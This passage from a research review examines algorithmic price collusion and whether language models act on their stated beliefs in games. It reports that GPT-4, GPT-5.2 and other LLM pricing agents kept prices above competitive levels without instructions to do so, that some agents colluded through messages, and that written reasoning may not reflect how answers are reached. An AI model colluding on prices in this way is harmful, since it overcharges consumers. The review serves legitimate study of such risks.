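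These results show that high prices do not require punishment, but not whether punishment kept prices high in the 2020 simulations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt that market, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and then switched learning off. They reproduced the original finding. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price for one round, its rival's price fell too. Prices then returned to their earlier level in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

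They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices later returned to their earlier levels. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price increases. If the algorithms follow a punishment rule, it also punishes a rival for becoming less competitive. Such a rule is still possible, because it could respond to any departure from the agreed prices.

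The return to high prices is even weaker evidence, because both explanations predict it. With learning off, the last pair of prices determines the next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. For 89% of the trained pairs of algorithms, only one such outcome was possible, so prices returned to it from every starting point, whatever had disturbed them. Calvano and colleagues found the same property in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as the ability to restart cooperation after any deviation.

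Training still matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers, prices returned exactly in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average. With trained pairs, prices returned in 99% of trials, taking five rounds on average.

Calvano and colleagues had a further argument that the algorithms were punishing price cuts. After a small forced cut, both algorithms went below the imposed price before recovering. They thought a mechanical return to a resting point would not explain this. But a system with a single resting point can pass through low prices on its way there, and most paths in the example they drew did so.

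A punishment scheme should also make deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze each partner's strategy and computed the best possible reply, allowing the deviator to keep changing its price and to anticipate every reaction. This reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both algorithms were already best-responding in only one pair. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues, in which both algorithms best-responded on the path of play in about half the sessions and the average loss from not best-responding was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure counts only a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response to the rival's final strategy, so the two accounts don't quite match. Differences in training explain part of the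 gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best reply was 10.4%.

They also tested whether an algorithm carries its strategy to new opponents. On a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, algorithms averaged 0.67 against their training partners and 0.13 against algorithms from other training runs. Against a scripted rival that cooperates until somebody undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever, 77% of the algorithms undercut within four rounds. An algorithm that had learned to expect punishment from opponents in general should not have undercut.

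The learned response therefore deters a single price cut by the training partner, but not the most profitable deviation. The algorithms never find that deviation because they have stopped experimenting, much as Ann never tried cooperating with tit-for-tat.

These findings all concern one small algorithm in one simulated market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.23 with 200. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

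### Language models as pricing agents

A language model can set prices without first training in the market, which removes one practical obstacle to using it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 previous rounds, but not the demand formula. It also wrote plans and insights that it could read in the next round. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and could communicate only through prices.

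Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices exceeded the Nash level under both versions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were higher under the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked directly, agents with either set of instructions said in 20 out of 20 samples that undercutting sells more, so the sentence added to the second version did not give them new information.

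In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first instructions with GPT-5.2, a newer and stronger model that reasons at length before answering. It still priced above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 43% of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit, compared with 85% for the Q-learners after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Fish and colleagues also report the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

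Fish and colleagues used the agents' written plans to test why the agents kept prices high. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but this alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

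The experiment shows that a plan in the prompt affects the next price. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars kept prices high in the original runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues point out that agents may act on this fear without writing it down. In support, they note that the inserted sentences had less effect on agents with the first set of instructions, whose prices were already higher.

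They also looked for punishment in the prices. Under the first instructions, a price 0.10 lower in one round was associated with a rival's price about 0.01 lower in the next, and part of that reduction carried over to later rounds. They describe this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. But if the same response applied to a one-round cut from 1.92 to 1.66, the agent making the cut would gain about 0.07 and later lose about 0.03 to the rival's reaction, so the reaction would not deter the cut. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the small price changes in the data, or they might expect a reaction that would not come.

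Collusion makes sense only for a seller who cares about the future, so two experiments tested whether patience affects the agents' prices. Fish and colleagues changed the second set of instructions to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly moved, from 1.69 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, different time horizons over which to maximise profit. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged about the competitive price. The results could differ because Fish and colleagues stated a general preference for early profit rather than a specific horizon, or because the experiments used different models.

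Most of the experiments by Keppo and colleagues mixed agents of different kinds.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner with learning off | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
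| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing agents usually lowered prices, except when the agents differed only in size. In that case, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The number of sellers had no consistent effect, since three charged more than two, though they took longer to settle. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the Nash level when the two sellers used different versions of their instructions. The agent whose instructions led to lower prices earned more than its rival.

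Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the agents collude. They add that another model, GPT-5-mini, showed the same main patterns and responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

### Marketplaces of buyers and sellers

In the pricing experiments, a formula simulates the buyers. Other simulations use language models for both buyers and sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft Research, agents representing consumers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and trade. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so researchers can calculate the value of each trade and compare the total with the best possible total.

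Such an environment can reveal the procedures buyers follow. For example, a buyer that accepts the first satisfactory offer needs no belief about what other sellers would have offered. With buyers like this, a seller gains more by responding quickly than by cutting its price or improving its product. Researchers can test for this procedure by keeping the offers the same and changing the order in which they arrive, because a buyer that compares all of them should choose the same one each time.

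Sellers can adapt to such habits. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso (2026) on what he calls vertical tacit collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. These strategies harm consumers without any agreement between the platform and the sellers. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with several products to sell divided the markets between them without communicating. Agents that can send messages may use them to collude, as models did in a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues mention.

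### German fuel stations

Real markets have higher stakes and offer much less information about the players. Germany requires fuel stations to publish their prices, and pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to estimate how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

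Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary for competition lawyers, explain that they did not know which stations had bought the pricing software, so they inferred it from four features of each station's pricing: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

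Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, reasoning that head offices help pay for new technology. They found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

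The size of the effect depends on the version of the analysis. An earlier working paper by Assad put the average increase at 9%, and the increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software at 28%. The pattern was the same in both versions. It suggests that the software affected competition, because software that only forecast demand better should also have helped stations without rivals.

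Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. They compare this to a punishment strategy or to price matching. Punishment resembles what Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulations, but somebody could write price matching as a one-line rule.

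### Fast and slow sellers

Brown and MacKay studied online retailers whose pricing rules react to rivals at different speeds. *Learning to Charge More* summarises their theory as showing that simple rules of this kind can raise prices without any coordination. To see why, suppose that in the simulated market above, one seller's software immediately resets its price to the most profitable reply to the other's current price. The other seller knows this, but can change its own price only once a week.

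The slow seller should charge 1.64 rather than 1.47. The fast seller's best reply is then about 1.55, and the slow seller earns 0.237 instead of 0.223, while the fast seller earns 0.295. Both prices are above the Nash level, although neither seller punishes the other. The fast seller takes its rival's price as given, and the slow seller exploits this, as Bob did with a no-regret learner.

In this example, the sales records would be identical whether a person or a program chose the slow seller's price. That price, 1.64, makes sense only given a correct belief about how the fast seller's software will react. A manager might hold that belief and type in the price, or the slow seller's own software might have found it by trial and error.

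### Estimating values from low regret

Search engines sell advertising positions in auctions, and economists want to know how much a click is worth to each advertiser. The usual method infers these values from the bids by assuming that the bids form a Nash equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that each bidder uses some form of no-regret learning, and they apply their method to data from Microsoft's auctions.

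For example, suppose an advertiser could get 60 clicks a day for $30, 100 clicks for $80 or 120 clicks for $130, depending on its bid, and always chooses the bid that gets 100. If a click is worth *v* dollars, the middle bid does at least as well as the low one when 100*v* − 80 is at least 60*v* − 30, so *v* must be at least $1.25. It does at least as well as the high one when *v* is at most $2.50. Any value in this range leaves the advertiser with no regret. If the economist allows regret of up to $2 a day, the range widens to $1.20–$2.60.

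*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), by Nisan and Noti, estimates a bidder's value as the single number at which the bidder's actual bids would imply the least regret. Nisan and Noti tested this method in experiments with people. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that the method predicted better than classical models, and that Noti and Syrgkanis had more success than classical methods at predicting how bidders would respond to changes such as a different supply of advertising space.

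The method makes no assumptions about the bidder's beliefs or how its software works, so it suits opaque bidders. But it assumes low regret to estimate the value of a click, so the same bids cannot confirm that regret was low. If a click were worth $4 to the advertiser above, the middle bid would be costing it $30 a day, but the method would still estimate the value at no more than $2.50.

Regret also doesn't show why a seller keeps its price high. If two sellers both charge 1.92 for a long time, each has a regret of about 0.07 per round, because charging 1.66 would have earned 0.41 against the rival's recorded prices. This calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller who correctly expects any cut to start a price war has the same regret as one who has never tried a cut.

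### What market data cannot separate

At least three explanations fit the German fuel data. First, the software may follow a procedure, matching price cuts automatically or responding to them as it has learned to, without forecasting what competitors will do. Second, a manager who believes that competitors' software will match any cut within minutes has a reason to keep prices high, whatever her own software does. Third, neighbouring stations may buy their software from the same supplier, which could coordinate their prices or use one station's data to advise another. Clark and Ershov note that nobody outside the firms observes which product each station uses.

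More price records of the same kind would not settle the matter, because they contain only the price cuts firms chose to make against the competitors they happened to have. The adoption dates are also inferred from behaviour, so a manager who began to change prices faster by hand could count as an adopter. A list of which station uses which product, which Clark and Ershov want authorities to collect, would help with the third explanation but leave the first two unresolved.

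Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulations before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts with a punishment strategy. Forcing a price cut and watching the response would probably not be enough to identify such a strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that some algorithms lowered their prices after a cut and then raised them again, as a punishment strategy would, but reacted the same way to price increases and lost most of their coordination with unfamiliar rivals. Testing the software also cannot show what the manager who chose it believes. To test a language model, the authority would also need the firm's exact instructions, because changing one or two sentences was enough to move prices in experiments by Fish and colleagues.

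## Do language models act on the beliefs they state?

In 2023, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes overlooked or changed its own beliefs about an opponent when it chose an action. Later experiments measure the gap between belief and action more precisely, much as economists do with people. People best-respond to their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. Researchers may state the model's belief in the prompt, read it from the model's written reasoning or ask for it in a separate question, and these three methods have given different results.

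### When the prompt supplies the belief

An experimenter who tells a model how its opponent thinks only has to check whether the model acts on that information. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models this way, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the prompt, they told each model its opponent's level in the level-*k* framework, and the model had to find the best reply in three one-shot games.

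One was the beauty contest, in which eleven players each choose a number from 1,250 to 8,761 and the player closest to 0.9 times the average wins a prize. Level-0 players choose at random, so they average about 5,005. Level-1 players choose 90% of that, or 4,505, and level-2 players choose 4,054. Players at higher levels choose lower numbers, approaching 1,250, the Nash equilibrium.

In the money request game, designed by Arad and Rubinstein, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

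The last game was a new six-by-six payoff table with letters for actions and no story, so the models could not have read about it. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell. If level 0 chooses at random, the row player's best choices at levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A, so each of these levels has a different action.

Most of the models found the best reply even to opponents who reasoned several levels deep, and models trained to reason at length did better than the others. Errors were most common in the beauty contest and seem to have been mainly arithmetic, since accuracy often rose considerably when Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli accepted answers within 10% of the target instead of 5%. Their scoring is also stricter than the game's rules. Against ten players who all choose 4,505, any number from about 3,430 to 4,504 wins the prize, but only numbers within 5% of 4,054 counted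 as correct.

### What models assume about an opponent

When the prompt did not specify a level of reasoning, most models stopped at level 3 or 4 in the beauty contest, although many could go deeper. The exceptions were o3-mini, which usually went to level 9, and Mistral Small, which usually stopped at level 1. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out the level-4 answer of 3,285, then returned to the level-3 answer of 3,650 because it expected most players to stop by then. Going back was reasonable if that expectation was right, since a player gains nothing by reasoning further than the opponents' behaviour warrants.

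The models also chose differently depending on the opponent. In a standard version of the contest, with numbers from 0 to 100 and a fraction of two thirds, every model's most common level of reasoning against a human was between 2 and 4. Against a copy of itself, every model chose the equilibrium. In some runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet assumed that other language models would reason slightly deeper than people, and reasoned one level deeper than that.

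These runs show that the models' choices depend on how the opponent is described, but they are weak evidence that the models act on their beliefs. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli inferred the depth of reasoning from the choice and the text around it. A choice of 3,650 indicates a belief in level-2 opponents only if the model best-responds to its beliefs, and that is what needs to be shown.

### Rules of choice when reasoning goes in circles

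In the money request game, the best reply to 11 is 20, which starts the chain of reasoning again. In the only equilibrium, players randomize, asking for 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Against such an opponent, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average.

None of the models cycled through the levels in repeated runs. Some turned to the equilibrium, and others used simple rules, such as choosing the lowest or highest number. These rules also appeared within equilibrium reasoning. In one run, o3-mini worked out that every request from 15 to 20 was equally good, then chose 15 because the lowest number was a natural focal point. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that such rules were stable for each model, differed between models and did not match known human biases. Making the text generation more random made little difference.

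They treat concentrating on one or two numbers as a failure to randomise. But a model that always asks for 15 is acting consistently with its beliefs if it expects the opponent to play the equilibrium mixture. The habit hurts the model only when the opponent knows about it and can ask for 14, which earns the opponent 34, or when the opponent is a copy that also asks for 15, which leaves each with only 15.

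A language model can refer to an equilibrium in its explanation without playing it. The word "Nash" appeared in 466 of DeepSeek V3's 500 written explanations, but its request fell in the equilibrium range in only 103 of those cases (22%). A random request would fall in that range 60% of the time. "Nash" appeared in 345 of DeepSeek R1's explanations, and its request fell in the range in 332 of those cases (96%).

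### Games that reveal the depth of reasoning

In many games, a player's move doesn't reveal how far they have reasoned. In Ann and Bob's game, levels 1, 3 and 5 all play *a*. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) finds the same problem in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to test language models. Two players divide a pool of items, and the best reply to any claim is to claim everything else. If level 0 claims a certain bundle, level 1 claims the rest and level 2 claims the original bundle, so levels 0 and 2 can't be told apart by their claims.

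Zhang and Sarkar therefore use games in which each level of reasoning, up to a maximum, leads to a different action. Their main example, Ring 11–20, has five players in a circle. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points if their number is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's, and 3 extra points if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's.

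A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20, so they pick 17 and expect 27 points. A level-2 player picks 14 and expects 24 points, and a level-3 player picks 11 and expects 21. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11, so they pick 18, which earns the smaller bonus for a total of 21 points. Going 3 lower than the neighbours would give 18 points, and picking 20 would give 20.

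| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 20 |

Players at levels 0 to 9 all make different choices. The jumps between those choices also make a shortcut detectable, because a model that continued the pattern of subtracting 3 would wrongly pick 8 at level 4.

The other three games have almost constant steps, so they cannot reveal this shortcut. In the money request game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and earns a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. In the all-pay auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand still receives 80% of it, and the other player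 receives nothing.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose exactly the right action in 71% to 92.5% of trials, depending on the model and game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one level in at least 91%.

To compare beliefs with actions, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's written reasoning without seeing the player's choice and extracted the action the player expected from the opponent. The level implied by this expectation nearly always matched the level of the player's action. When Sonnet made a mistake, it usually computed each step correctly but stopped one step early. It acted on the belief it stated, but that belief put the opponent one level too low.

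The true agreement between belief and action is probably lower. Zhang and Sarkar could compare the two only when both matched a level, which excludes confused reasoning more often than clear reasoning. The prompts also described low levels in words but named higher ones by number, which could have contributed to Sonnet's errors at higher levels.

### Inferring the level from past actions

In another set of trials, the models received no description of the opponent but could look up 30 of its past actions. The opponent made logit errors, which were rarest at the highest precision, λ = 10. The table gives the range across the four models at that precision. The last column gives the score of an ideal player who knows the exact probability of each of the opponent's actions and maximises expected payoff.

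| Game | Models told the level | Models shown 30 actions | Ideal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring the level from play reduces accuracy sharply and unevenly across games. However, most of the drop could come from their scoring rule, which accepts only the best reply to the action a perfectly precise opponent would take. A player who maximises expected payoff also has to consider the opponent's errors.

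In the all-pay auction, for example, a level-1 opponent bids 1 with probability 67%, 2 with 22% and 3 with 7%. A bid of 2 counts as correct and earns 7.4 on average, but a bid of 3 earns 8.1. The ideal player is one level too high in most such cases, so it scores only 10% but is within one level 90% of the time. The models were within one level 78% to 90% of the time. In the demand game, the ideal player is never correct by this rule. The ring game was the only one in which all four models matched the target clearly more often than the ideal player would, which suggests that they sometimes responded only to the opponent's most common action.

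In the money request game, the models' choices may have been consistent with their beliefs even though they usually missed the target reply. The models identified a level-9 opponent, who usually asks for 52, almost exactly. The target reply was 50, but in 64 of 80 trials the models asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice. However, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, while asking for 70 earns 70 for certain. Asking for 70 was therefore better than the target reply, and it contradicts the models' belief only if they were nearly certain that the opponent would ask for 52.

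Sonnet's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice in 6% of these trials, and DeepSeek's did so in 66%. Every model was more accurate in such trials than in the others, with DeepSeek at 21% compared with 10%. Since the scoring treats the opponent as an exact level-*k* reasoner, this may only mean that models used level-*k* reasoning to choose when they wrote about it.

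### Hidden cards and dice

To judge whether an action fits a belief, an experimenter needs the whole probability distribution, not just the most likely move. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, asked for such distributions in games with hidden information, such as poker.

In Kuhn poker, the smallest game in the study, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a model holds the queen and the opponent opens by betting one more chip. In an equilibrium with bluffing, the first player bets a king three times as often as a jack, so Bayes' theorem makes the king 75% likely. This is the equilibrium posterior, the correct belief about an opponent who plays the equilibrium.

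If the model calls, it wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. Under the equilibrium posterior, calling loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding, so both actions are best responses. But if the model states that a jack and a king are equally likely, calling breaks even on average and is the only best response. Folding would then be inconsistent with the model's stated belief, even though it is reasonable against an equilibrium player.

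The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, three small open-weight models, without extended reasoning. The models also played Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel and Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's moves. The main runs recorded almost 1.2 million decisions. After each decision, the model gave probabilities for the opponent's possible cards or other hidden information, in response to a separate request that did not show which action it had chosen.

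The models' stated beliefs were poor. Kingston and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to turn a stated belief into the equilibrium posterior, so a 50–50 belief is 0.25 away from a 75–25 one. The models were 0.25 to 0.29 away on average, compared with about 0.35 for giving every possibility the same probability. Keeping the belief from the first decision of each hand would have been closer than any of the models, at about 0.17 to 0.18 on average. At later decisions, when the models could learn from the opponent's moves, they were 0.42 to 0.43 away, about the same as if they had never updated.

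This suggests that the models do not update their beliefs coherently, but it does not measure how accurate those beliefs were against the opponents they faced. Only one of the four opponents played the equilibrium. Another always bet, so its bets gave no information about its cards.

The next table compares the models' actions with the best responses to each belief. The chance columns show how often a random action would match one.

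| Model | Fits stated belief | Chance | Fits equilibrium posterior | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 38% | 58% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46% | 39% | 49% | 39% |

Qwen and Mistral chose better than chance, but overall their actions fitted their stated beliefs no better than they fitted the equilibrium posterior. The results differed between games. In Kuhn poker, Mistral's actions fitted its stated beliefs 67% of the time and the posterior 48% of the time, with chance at 50% for both. In Leduc poker, the figures were 55% and 65%, with chance at 48%.

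In Kuhn poker, OLMo made the same choice whenever the same actions were legal, whatever card it held. Kingston and colleagues found such fixed choices in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which equilibrium play would vary with the situation. Such a player follows a procedure that uses no beliefs, so its actions can match its stated beliefs only by coincidence.

In combinations where the model varied its choices in most decisions, Qwen's actions fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The Mistral and OLMo figures each rest on only four combinations.

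The fixed choices also depended on how the models generated text. In the main runs, a model always produced its most likely next word. With a little randomness added, OLMo's play in Kuhn poker varied with its card, but the average results on beliefs hardly changed.

The weak agreement between beliefs and actions could also come from a difference between the prompts. The prompt for a belief told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, but the prompt for an action did not describe the opponent. The model may therefore have had a different opponent in mind for each answer. Kingston and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out and plan to repeat it with matching prompts.

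### Changing the payoffs of a familiar game

A model's actions can also match its stated beliefs because it has memorized both. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma may predict that the other player will defect, and defect itself, without working out either. Researchers can detect this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each move a probability of one third. Suppose rock now wins 2 points from scissors, while the other wins are still worth 1. The equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. A model that still plays each move a third of the time is probably following a stored rule.

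Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to Zhang and Sarkar, models kept playing the standard strategy after the equilibrium had changed. The evidence is clearest when the change makes the familiar action strictly dominated, because then no belief about the opponent can justify it. In other cases, a model might keep its old choice because it expects the opponent to do something unusual.

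In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B gave perfect answers for well-known named games. They then gave the model random zero-sum payoff tables without names and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The model had four attempts at each game, and an answer counted as a success if the players' combined gain from switching strategies was small relative to the range of payoffs.

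| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Maxmin rule without mixing | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on small games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The maxmin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, did far better than the untrained model. Solved examples made the model worse, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that it was matching templates. Training on correct solutions to 2×2 and 3×3 games improved its results on larger games too, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

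These scores may understate what a model can do when allowed to reason at length. The test accepted answers only in a strict format, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer 8% of the time. The task also provides little evidence about beliefs, since a player can compute equilibrium play in a zero-sum game without forecasting what a particular opponent will do. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) also generate new games, because they expect stronger models to become too capable for tests built on fixed games.

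The opposite test keeps the game the same and changes only its description. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation rates differed significantly between wordings of the same prisoner's dilemma. The labels given to moves can also affect which one a model chooses. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), researchers relabelled the moves in rock-paper-scissors because models tend to choose "1" more often than "2" or "3".

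Kingston and colleagues rescaled all the payoffs, which should not affect a player who maximises expected payoff. On their distance measure, play shifted by 0.12 for Qwen, 0.08 for OLMo and 0.02 for Mistral. OLMo's play in Kuhn poker did not shift at all, but OLMo was also ignoring its cards, so stable play is not always a good sign.

### Why the studies disagree

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found close agreement between models' stated beliefs and their actions, as did Zhang and Sarkar, but Kingston and colleagues found little. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results, but no study has varied them one at a time.

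The source of the belief matters. If the prompt gives the opponent's level, the model doesn't have to infer it and only has to calculate a response. But a model may not use the belief it is given. Kingston and colleagues cite a study of the hidden-role game Werewolf by Gao and colleagues (2026), in which agents saw a ranking of suspects but chose the top suspect only about 21% of the time. That measure is strict, because a good player may have reasons to target someone else.

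Where the model states its belief also affects how easily its action can match that belief. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the model wrote down its expectation and then chose an action in the same response, so the choice could draw on the text just above it. Consistency is easier to achieve this way than in the poker experiment, where the model stated its belief in a separate response, after acting.

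A player in a one-shot game needs only one forecast. Poker and Liar's Dice are harder because the player must revise its belief after every move and work out how its own action will affect later play. Repeated games also seem to widen the gap between what a model predicts and how it plays. Akata and colleagues (2025), cited by Kingston and colleagues, found that GPT-4 could predict that an opponent would alternate between two actions but failed to act on the prediction. *Position* (2024) tests prediction of a partner and adaptation to it separately. Against partners who always repeated one action, Mistral Large 2 predicted the action more than 90% of the time, but its own play still fell short of the best reply.

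The studies also tested models of different strengths. The poker experiment used models of 12 to 14 billion parameters released in 2024. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested models from 2025, and Zhang and Sarkar models from 2026. None of the three studies includes the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Kingston and colleagues are running a larger experiment with models of about 30 billion parameters, including some that reason at length, but have not yet reported results. The newer models did better, but this could be because their tests were easier, since nobody has yet given old and new models the same games and questions.

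### What a written belief can prove

A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Zhang and Sarkar cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models often respond to features of a prompt that their explanations never mention, or justify answers they had already reached. Zhang and Sarkar therefore claim only that stated beliefs and actions are consistent, not that the beliefs cause the actions.

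When a model's stated belief and its action agree, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have used the belief to choose the action, chosen the action by some rule and then written a belief to justify it, or remembered both from descriptions of the game. When they disagree, the model may have ignored its belief or acted on a different expectation that it did not state. Kingston and colleagues point out that internal measurements can reveal more accurate beliefs than those a model states.

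Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that asking models for their reasoning had a small but consistent effect on the depth at which they played, much as asking people for their beliefs sometimes changes how they play.

Experimenters can get stronger evidence by changing the belief or the payoffs and predicting how the action should change. They could edit the written belief partway through a response and let the model continue, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans of pricing agents. If the written belief is that Bob will play *a* with probability 0.6, Ann's best response is *a*. If an experimenter changes the number to 0.9, her best response becomes *b*. A model that switches to *b* is using the written number, at least in that response. A model that still plays *a* is not best-responding to it.

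Editing the text shows that a model can use a written belief, but not that it forms one when nobody asks. To test this, an experimenter could leave beliefs out of the prompt and let the model watch Bob play. With the original payoffs, Ann should switch from *a* to *b* once the probability that Bob plays *a* exceeds 0.75. Raising her payoff when both play *a* from 2 to 2.5 raises that threshold to about 0.86. If the model, playing as Ann, has seen Bob play *a* in 80% of many rounds, it should choose *b* with the original payoffs and *a* with the new ones. A model that chooses this way across many such payoff changes behaves as if it had a belief near 0.8, even if it never writes one down.

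## Recovering the procedure of an opaque model

When a language model plays as though it expected Bob to choose *a* 80% of the time, some procedure in its weights produces that behaviour. Researchers have looked for such procedures either by searching for a short program that predicts the model's moves or by measuring the model's internal activity while it plays.

### Searching for a program that fits

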